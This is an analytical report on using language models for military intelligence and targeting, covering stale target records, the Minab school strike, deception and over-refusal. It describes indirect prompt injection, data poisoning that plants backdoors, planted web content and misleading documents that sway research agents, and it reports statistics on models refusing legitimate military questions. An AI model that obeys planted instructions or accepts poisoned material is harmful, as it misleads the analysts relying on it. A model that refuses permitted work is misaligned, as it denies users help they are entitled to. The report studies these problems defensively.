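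Staff also need a list of every document used. The software should record which documents entered the context window, because a model's own list may be wrong. Each sentence in the answer should cite the reports it draws on. *Mind2Report* (2026) found that leading commercial models often put all their citations at the end, so readers can't reliably match them to claims. To find omissions, staff can start with the documents that no sentence cites.

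The citations need checking. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) examined 150 claims from an earlier system called SmartBook. About 84% of the claims had at least partial support, and 81% of the citations were at least partly relevant. According to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), no system it covered fully met the standard for verified intelligence. That standard requires traceable sources for every claim, calibrated confidence, a product that shows where sources disagree, and review by an analyst.

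The last check is a separate search for contrary evidence. Software can give the model one report at a time and ask whether the report conflicts with the statement that the 4th Brigade will cross on Thursday. Each input is short, so a report's position and the presence of look-alike reports matter much less. With 200 tokens of instructions per report, 400 reports total about 213,000 input tokens, or a little over $2 at OpenAI's list price for Astra, plus the cost of the answers.

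If this search also catches 95% of contrary reports, and its misses are independent of the first run's, the chance of missing at least one of the six falls from 26% to 1.5%. The real figure will be higher, because the same model tends to misread the same reports twice. The search also cannot find a conflict that no single report contains. One report may place the brigade's fuel trucks at a certain depot, and another may say the road from that depot is flooded. An analyst has to connect the two reports or ask the model directly about the fuel supply.

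## Keeping the model's picture of the world current

Searching for contrary reports doesn't help if every report is out of date. Old information can get into a model's answer from its training, from a retrieved document, or from a database the documents draw on, and each source needs a different correction.

| What is out of date | Example | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact learned in training | The model names a brigade's former commander | A current document in the prompt |
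| A retrieved document | The search returns last month's order instead of yesterday's | Removing or marking replaced documents |
| A database record | A closed barracks still appears as occupied | A new observation, entered in the database |

Buying a newer model helps only with facts learned in training. Retrieval can replace those facts with current ones, but if the database is wrong, the model receives the error from an official source.

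### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Vendors usually state a single training cutoff for each model, but the model's knowledge of a given subject may stop months or years earlier. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a model trained on text up to June has seen only a little of what they will eventually write about May. Web collections also contain many old pages. One made in 2026 may include pages last edited in 2019 and several past versions of the same encyclopedia article. Developers remove exact copies, but slightly different versions can survive and outnumber the current one.

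Suppose a brigade's headquarters moves before the training cutoff, and the training data contains 500 pages that give the old town and five that give the new one. A model that reproduces these proportions will name the new town about 1% of the time. A new president's name soon becomes common in the training data because thousands of people write about the change, but few people write about a provincial garrison. The effective cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge of a subject is current, is therefore probably earlier for garrisons than for presidents. This may also be why the models Dahl and colleagues tested did badly on the newest court cases.

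A buyer can estimate the effective cutoff by collecting changes with known dates, such as new commanders and base closures, and asking the model about them without supplying documents. Accuracy should fall around the date when the model's knowledge of the subject ends. The tester should count outdated answers separately from confabulations, which were never true, because a current document is likely to fix the outdated ones. The software should also put today's date in the prompt, because the model may otherwise answer as if it were still the year its training data ends.

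### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model may keep to a fact it learned in training when a newer document contradicts it, or it may accept an outdated document over a correct fact it learned. In a simplified picture, the model multiplies the odds it learned in training by the weight it gives the document. Suppose a document reports a new location and the model gives it a weight of 50. If training favoured the old location by 99 to 1, the model gives the new one a probability of 50/(50 + 99), or about 34%. If training favoured the old location by only 2 to 1, the probability is 50/52, or about 96%. If training favours facts about famous subjects more strongly, models should be more likely to follow a document about an obscure subject than one about a famous subject.

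Several 2026 tests described earlier measured parts of this problem. GPT-4.1 got about eight of Truong and colleagues' 22 questions about direction wrong even when the prompt included the cities' true coordinates, though some of the errors may have been slips in comparing numbers. The models that Palnitkar and colleagues tested often answered simple questions without opening the files, so in those cases a current document could not have corrected their answers.

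Outdated documents cause the opposite error. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave models old statutes, the models' scores fell. Most of the downloadable models in that study had not learned any Thai law beforehand, so they would have had little basis for rejecting an old version.

None of these tests gave a model a target record that a newer image contradicts. A model has probably learned almost nothing about an ordinary building in a provincial town, so its answers will tend to follow whatever the record contains.

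### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, while it was in session. Reports give different death tolls. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, cites Iranian state media for at least 175 dead. Livingstone cites UN and Iranian officials for at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a later count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives Bloomberg's figure of more than 150, including at least 123 children.

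The counts may differ partly because they include different people. Common Dreams' *'A Threat to the Constitution'* (2026) quotes a congressman's breakdown that reaches 156 only by including a teacher's unborn child. The condition of the remains also made counting difficult. According to Outlook India, searchers recovered more than 1,000 remains and body parts from the site.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran might have hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. American forces had been attacking an Iranian naval base next to the school. Officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

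The school building had once been part of that base. The Post found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. A Post reporter cited by Gizmodo noted that the school's colourful murals had been visible there for at least eight years.

An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

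The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery used was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. Its age alone cannot explain the mistake, unless the image was too poor to show them. Someone may have misread the image, or no one may have checked it against a military label from an earlier assessment.

Reports also differ on what the military thought the building was. One person told the Post that it was on the target list as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether officials had confused the two buildings. Bloomberg's sources said the databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that ran the base.

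### Why the reviews missed the error

According to The New Indian Express, which relays Bloomberg's findings, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. The file passed through imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the site.

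The command may also have been warned directly. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* cites a July CNN report that senior officers received messages that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and needed fresh vetting. Officials added the targets to the strike list anyway. American procedure includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested one for this site.

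Some personnel expected Maven to find outdated or inconsistent records for them, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Straits Times, also carrying Bloomberg's reporting, says Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Palantir denied responsibility for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had failed, according to Outlook India. Both accounts could be true, because officers can rely on software for a check that its maker never promised. A polished display of data that looks current makes it easier to assume that the software performs that check. A buyer should get a written list of the checks that a system performs on its records.

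Much of this account depends on unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg. Several outlets repeat the officials' claims, and Outlook India credits the Post with findings that other outlets credit to Bloomberg. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent sources.

### Whether AI was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials blamed human analysts. In their view, the analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the target database. The compound was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. AI at the time mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets, while the base was a fixed site that planners already knew. A former senior defence official also told the Post that he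 would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people. He cites a Reuters report that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. His claim is plausible for a model with web access and instructions to look for civilian use. It is much less plausible for a model that sees only the official file, and one on a classified network may have no web access. His article dates from March, months before Bloomberg reported on how officers had relied on Maven.

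No public evidence shows that the school was targeted because of a language model's error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says AI's role in the strike is unclear, but also that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list. If so, Maven may have ranked a site that was already in the database. The Post reports that Maven generally suggested targets and issued coordinates during the planning, but the New York Times attributes the coordinates for this strike to officers. To assign blame to Anthropic's model Claude, which Maven used at the time, investigators would need logs of the documents Claude received and the text it produced, and the Pentagon has released no such logs.

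No one has publicly established that Claude processed the school's file. If it did, the file would have contained a military label and probably nothing to contradict it, because the analyst's note was in a separate tool. Claude could have summarised every sentence correctly and still described the school as a naval facility, and comparing the summary with the file would not have revealed the error.

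### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

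Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible, which Washington denies. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

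Congress has tried to force disclosure. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that include the attack on the school, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*. The House scheduled a vote for the next day on whether to advance them.

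### How quickly records become wrong

If a share c of sites changes use each year, and nobody updates the records, the share of records that are wrong after t years is

1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

Suppose, as an invented rate, that 2% of sites change use each year. A seven-year-old record would then be wrong for about 13% of sites (1 − 0.98⁷). That figure includes sites that changed and later returned to their old use.

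| Age of the record | Share of sites that have changed use |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% |
| 3 years | 6% |
| 7 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 18% |
| 20 years | 33% |

The older ages in the table are realistic. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

In a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records, about 130 would have changed use. Many of these changes, such as a barracks becoming an ammunition store, would not matter legally. But if one change in twenty turned a site into a school, a clinic or housing, the list would include six or seven such places, and a model that summarised the records perfectly would still describe all 1,000 sites as military.

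Some sites change much faster than the average. Suppose 90% of sites change at 1% a year and the other 10% at 11%, so the overall rate starts at the same 2%. After seven years about 12% of the records are wrong, and nearly half of those are for the fast-changing sites. Military land beside a growing town is probably in that group, so staff should check it more often than a missile base in the desert.

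### Dates, expiry rules and public maps

Each record needs one date for its newest evidence and another for its last review. At Minab, repeated reviews left the old label in place, so a recent review date could have made the record look current. A summary should keep the evidence date next to the claim, for example "listed as a naval facility; latest image 2019". Ordinary software can calculate each record's age and mark the old ones before a model reads them.

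An expiry rule prevents staff from nominating a target once its evidence passes a certain age. If the military will accept a share e of wrong records at the age limit, the limit is

t = ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − c)

If 2% of records go out of date each year, a 5% limit on the chance that a record is out of date allows records to be about two and a half years old, and a 1% limit allows about six months. A stricter limit requires more work. Checking 10,000 sites every six months means about 55 checks a day, and for each one someone has to look at new evidence rather than reapprove the old file.

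Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. The software would have to check individual buildings, because the site beside the Minab school was still a military base and a check of the whole compound could have classified it as military.

Public maps also have gaps. Suppose the comparison catches 60% of the 130 or so changed sites in the list of 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would produce about 120 alerts, roughly two thirds of them correct, which a small team could investigate. But it would miss about 50 changed sites, so 6% of the unflagged records would be wrong. The absence of an alert is therefore only weak evidence that a record is current.

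Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. No published test measures how many stale records the new checks catch or how many false alarms they raise.

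Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, a person has to correct the database entry. Otherwise the warning may stay in Maven, as the 2019 note stayed in the analyst's tool, and the next planner who uses the database will see the old label.

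## Detecting material planted to deceive

A record can also be wrong because an enemy wanted it to be. Denial means hiding the truth, for example with camouflage or radio silence, while deception means supplying a false account, such as dummy tanks or a forged order. Armies usually combine the two, because people believe a false account more easily when they can't see the evidence against it.

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. They concealed the real preparations and created a fictitious army group in southeast England under General George Patton, with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. The Germans already expected Calais, because it was the shortest crossing, so each false report confirmed what they believed. Juan Pujol García, a double agent whom the Germans trusted, sent them reports from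 a network of 27 invented informants. Three days after the landings he told his German handlers that Normandy was a diversion, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. American deception planners call this Magruder's principle, which holds that it is easier to strengthen an enemy's existing belief than to change it.

Language models seem to have a similar weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches a wrong answer they already found plausible.

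### How false material reaches a model

An enemy can publish false pages hoping that developers will include them in training data. Researchers call this data poisoning. The same pages can affect a model sooner if it searches the web while answering. A classified network may block the web, but it still holds intercepts, captured files and informants' reports. An enemy who knows this material is being collected can plant false information in all of it.

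A document can also contain text written as an instruction to the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and the documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, but this learned behavior can fail. If a captured file contains an instruction for AI systems to leave the file out of their summaries, a model may obey it, though a human reader would find it suspicious.

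False documents can work without any such instruction. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that search for sources and write reports, describes coordinated pages that fabricate a consensus. It also describes documents that steer an agent's later searches when it reads them early on.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of planted web content is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026) counted more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The network only republishes posts from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels.

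Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (March 2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure the following month. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

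Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources are scarce, rather than successful manipulation. This is less reassuring for intelligence staff than for people who ask about major news, because intelligence questions often concern obscure places and units that an enemy is actively hiding. An enemy that hides this information creates a data void, which it can then fill with deceptive material.

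Later audits have not settled the size of the problem. A test by the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named Pravda as a source in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The Decoder reports that in another NewsGuard audit, 6 of 10 chatbots repeated a fabricated story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites directly but instead cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK, so blocking websites is only a partial defence.

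NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that they repeated false news claims more than 28% of the time. The test covered false claims in general, so it does not measure Pravda's influence. Results for a single product also change over time. Claude gave false information in reply to 3 of 45 questions in May 2025, but NewsGuard reported worse results in 2026, including on Iranian claims about the war.

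Leaked documents show an intention to influence models. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a Russian contractor planned about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, as well as monthly edits to sway search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents are not evidence that the plan worked.

### How few documents can alter a model

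Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested data poisoning by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of every size tested. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

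The backdoor made the models produce gibberish and did not teach them a false fact, so Centrum.cz's article overstates the result when it claims that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so nothing counteracts the poisoned documents, whereas thousands of true pages contradict a false claim about a well-known event. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) cites research in which false beliefs became much more common as the share of false text in further training rose, which suggests that the proportion of false text matters for beliefs.

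If only five true pages mention a provincial garrison, a few dozen false ones could be a large majority. No published experiment has tested this on a leading commercial model, and buyers can't inspect the training data, so staff should treat anything a model recalls about enemy forces as an unsourced claim. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, so a military that trains a model on intercepts gives the enemy a way to influence it.

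### Tests with false and conflicting documents

Several 2026 tests put false documents among true ones. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents 100 tasks. Without a misleading document in the search results, none of the agents' reports endorsed the chosen false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did. Adding more misleading documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

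The timing of the false material mattered more than its quantity. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the material before starting their research, but in 85.5% when they received it just before writing the report. A late message that seems to settle a question therefore needs extra checking, although staff have the least time to check it.

Zhu and colleagues used only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading before the test. The five included all three models that powered the main agents. Those three models could identify the documents as misleading when asked, yet often relied on them during other tasks.

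*DRNOISE* (2026) used 100 questions about business records. A model had to work out the true answer from several records, while one added document stated a false answer outright. With that document added, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and it ran fewer searches. The test favours the deceiver, because no true document states the answer. Intelligence analysts often face the same disadvantage, since they may have to infer a real plan from fuel deliveries and troop movements while a forged order states a false one plainly.

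In follow-up tests of remedies, GPT-5.4 started from 12 correct answers out of 100. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its score to 28. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67, though they were worded with this kind of attack in mind. When the researchers gave the model all the records directly, along with the false document, it got 91 right, so much of the failure came from the model stopping its search too soon.

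In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models that can recognise a reliable source also use that knowledge. They gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' track records. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Asking a model which source is more reliable is therefore a poor test of whether it considered reliability in reaching its conclusion.

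None of these tests used military documents. The closest is WARBENCH, which added conflicting reports to its military scenarios but did not test whether models could recognise a planted report.

### Counting copies as independent confirmation

Double counting, as with the two reports of a river crossing, does more harm as the copies multiply. Suppose staff put the chance of an attack at 10%, then receive three reports of one, each four times as likely if the attack is coming as if it is not. If n of the reports are independent,

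odds after the reports = odds before × 4ⁿ

A 10% chance of attack is odds of 1 to 9. If each independent report multiplies the odds by 4, three reports raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%. If all three repeat one source, they count as one report, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. An analyst or model that misses the common source would therefore rate the attack "very likely" when the evidence supports only "unlikely".

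Sources can also be partly dependent, such as two observers who talk to each other before reporting. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a formula for this. If the correlation between the reports' errors is ρ, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so it gives only a rough guide to the middle rows of the table.

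| Correlation between errors | What three reports are worth | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 reports | 88% |
| 0.25 | 2 reports | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 reports | 47% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 report | 31% |

A report of an attack is weaker evidence if the enemy may control the source. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and an honest source would report one 80% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it is not. A report from a source known to be honest raises the chance of an attack to 31%. If there is a 25% chance that the enemy controls the source and sends the report whether or not an attack is coming, the report is only about twice as likely when the attack is real (0.85 against 0.40), and it raises the chance of an attack to only 19%.

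Metales and colleagues measured how often models make the copying error. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
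| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The copies clearly affected the two small models, which can run on a laptop, and the note did not significantly help. For the Gemini models, the rise from one report to three was too small to rule out chance. This fits *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, which found that most models heavily discount exact repetition.

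Rewording is more of a problem for the larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36% with a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. Military reporting constantly produces reworded copies because each headquarters translates or summarises the same message.

These are older models, and newer ones can use information about a report's origin, though not consistently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, two speakers relayed either the same original record or separate ones. That difference changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. In another comparison with a different design, it changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

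*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which sources models prefer when facts conflict. Its main result, as Metales and colleagues summarise it, is that models prefer institutional sources, but repetition by a less credible source can reverse that preference.

### Whether models are worse than human analysts

No published study seems to have tested models and intelligence analysts on the same planted material. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, few studies in its field use adversarial tests or evaluation by human analysts.

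People make the same mistakes. Psychologists call counting copied reports as separate sources "correlation neglect", and Shao and colleagues cite human studies of it. The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons relied heavily on one defector, known as Curveball, for its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. His false claims had reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that leading models are worse than analysts at counting sources, though the small models in the table probably are worse than a trained analyst who has read the note.

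A language model may obey instructions hidden in a captured file, which a person is unlikely to do. Commercial models also make deception easier to plan, because an enemy can buy access to the model its target uses and see which false reports it accepts. In 1944 the Allies had to decipher German messages to learn which lies had worked. If every headquarters uses the same model, one successful lie may mislead all of them in the same way.

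These errors are more dangerous at high speed, because a staff that nominates a thousand targets in a day has little time to check where each report came from. The CIA journal article *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative. However, software can trace the origin of every report in a collection, which a human staff rarely has time to do.

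### Tracing each claim to its origin

For each claim, the record should identify the original observer, how that observer could have known it, and everyone who passed it on. Ordinary software can then group the reports by origin before a model reads them. Pujol's 27 informants would have formed a single group, because everything they supposedly saw reached Germany through him. Agencies often hide informants' identities from each other, though, so two agencies may cite the same informant under different code names. Only an officer with access to both files can discover that.

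When the origin is missing, software can look for similar text, but this catches only lightly edited copies. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten. A second detector looked for reports that added no new names to an earlier one. When both detectors ran on real articles containing inserted claims, and phi4 was given only one report from each group, it accepted 9% of lies spread by copying, down from 57–67%. It accepted 14% of those spread by rewriting, and 34% when the rewrites included invented details. The filter also lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. It does not protect against sources that agree on a lie without copying each other.

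Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models three reports from each of two sources, along with the exact reliability of every report. When errors in reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction. With it, they counted each source once, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The rule is correct for copies, but it discards information when one patrol makes three separate observations. The instruction should therefore be to count each observation once, so that three separate looks at a bridge count for more than three copies of one report.

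### Testing competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a technique in which an analyst lists several explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. Where an enemy may be deceiving, the list should include the possibility that the enemy wants the analyst to believe the leading explanation. An analyst expecting a river crossing on Thursday might draw up this table:

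| Evidence | If the crossing is real | If it is a feint |
|---|---|---|
| Three intercepts mention Thursday | Likely | Likely |
| Engineers practise bridging by day, in the open | Likely | Likely |
| Fuel and artillery shells move to the river at night | Likely | Unlikely |
| Field hospitals move forward | Likely | Unlikely |

Concealed preparations that take a lot of resources help an analyst choose between the two explanations, because an enemy is less likely to make them for a bluff. The intercepts and the bridging practice don't help, however many reports mention them. A model can draft such a table, but an analyst should decide which evidence would be hard to fake. "The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI" warns that models generate many convincing but wrong hypotheses. *Before the Action* (2026) let 15 models use this and other analytic techniques on 988 cases, but it graded the hypotheses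 they proposed, not how well they detected deception.

The wording of the question matters too. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that those most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. Staff who already expect a crossing should ask the question neutrally, then ask it again in separate conversations with wording that leans each way. If the answer changes with the wording, the evidence has not settled the matter. It also helps to record the model's answer before giving it any documents, since planted reports that match that answer are the most likely to succeed.

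### Separating documents from instructions

Hidden instructions pose less risk when the prompt marks where each document begins and ends and tells the model to treat the contents only as evidence. The model may still follow them, so the software should also limit the harm this can do. One design uses a model that can read documents but cannot search, send messages or change records. It fills in fixed fields such as date, place, unit and supporting quotation. Ordinary software rejects any entry in the wrong format and confirms that the quotation appears in the document. A second model, which has access to other tools, receives only the checked fields.

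This limits the damage, but a hidden instruction could still make the first model fill a field with the wrong unit or leave out a report. The software should record every document that produced no entry so that a person can check a sample. It should also extract all the text in a file, including text too small or faint for a person to see, and send an analyst any sentence addressed to an AI system. The analyst should keep the file, since such a sentence is evidence that someone expected a machine to read it.

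## When safety training blocks or softens military answers

A model may leave a report out of its summary because its developer trained it to avoid the subject, even when no enemy has tampered with the file. Developers train consumer models to decline requests that could help someone hurt people. Much military work involves hurting people or stopping others from doing so, and a model often can't tell a bomb-disposal officer's question from a bomb-maker's.

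### How models learn to refuse

Developers teach refusal during post-training. They train the model on examples of good answers, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, then use preference training to make such refusals more likely. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia et al., 2025) describes two approaches. OpenAI relies on human feedback, and GPT-4 produced 82% less disallowed content than GPT-3.5. Anthropic gives the model written rules and has it criticise and revise its own answers, which requires less human labelling. Many providers also run separate filters that check the model's inputs or outputs.

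Refusing to explain how insurgents hide roadside bombs does little harm in a consumer product, but a soldier who has to find those bombs needs the answer. The same question has a different right response in military use, which is a form of concept shift. Telling the model "I am a soldier" doesn't solve the problem, because the model cannot check the claim and a bomb-maker could make it too.

Vocabulary alone can make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition. The models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused 30.5% of those containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The effect persisted when the user stated that the work was authorised. Soldiers would find it hard to avoid words like "target" and "kill".

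### Refusals, deflections, filters and bans

A user may fail to get a usable answer for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| What the user gets | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the model will not help (refusal) | Training treats the request as unsafe | A model with different training |
| Generalities or a change of subject (deflection) | Usually the same training | The same, if the user notices |
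| A blank, or text that stops mid-sentence | Often a filter outside the model | A change to the filter |
| A statement that the model lacks the information (abstention) | Missing knowledge or evidence | A document that contains the answer |
| A normal answer that the customer may not use for this purpose | A ban in the contract | A new contract or another supplier |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned contractual bans, which bind the customer. The model may still answer a request that the contract forbids, so the dispute is not evidence of how often Claude refuses military questions.

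### The EdgeRunner study

The largest published test of military refusals comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military language models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three of the company's own on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without AI assistance, and the main writer had spent 20 years in the special forces. The researchers asked them for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe.

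The table shows eight of the public models and one of EdgeRunner's. In the few remaining cases, the model said it lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 45.1% |
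| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 60.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.7% |

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. If 2% of a staff's questions resembled these, a model that refused 95% of such questions would refuse about 2% of all the staff's requests. A unit that hunts bomb-makers would probably have a far larger share refused. The public models were also ordinary commercial versions, and most have successors.

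EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in the result because the paper recommends building military models without the safety training that causes refusals. EdgeRunner released only a separate set of AI-written questions, so outsiders cannot check whether every question in the veterans' set was as legitimate as the company says.

The study did not check whether the answers were correct. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model then classified the responses that contained one. An evasive response without such a phrase would count as an answer, so the deflection rates are probably too low. The researchers had tried using the second model alone, but it labelled many full answers as refusals because their content triggered its safety training. A model that checks military reports for errors could fail in the same way.

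A high answer rate can also include confabulated answers. In the AI-written set of 1,047 questions, many terms are invented and many questions have no answer. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the carrier. DeepSeek R1 answered 67.1% of this set and responded that it lacked the information in only 1.6% of cases, so some of its answers were probably made up. GPT-5.2 refused 89.7%, which avoided many false answers but did not tell the user that the question was faulty.

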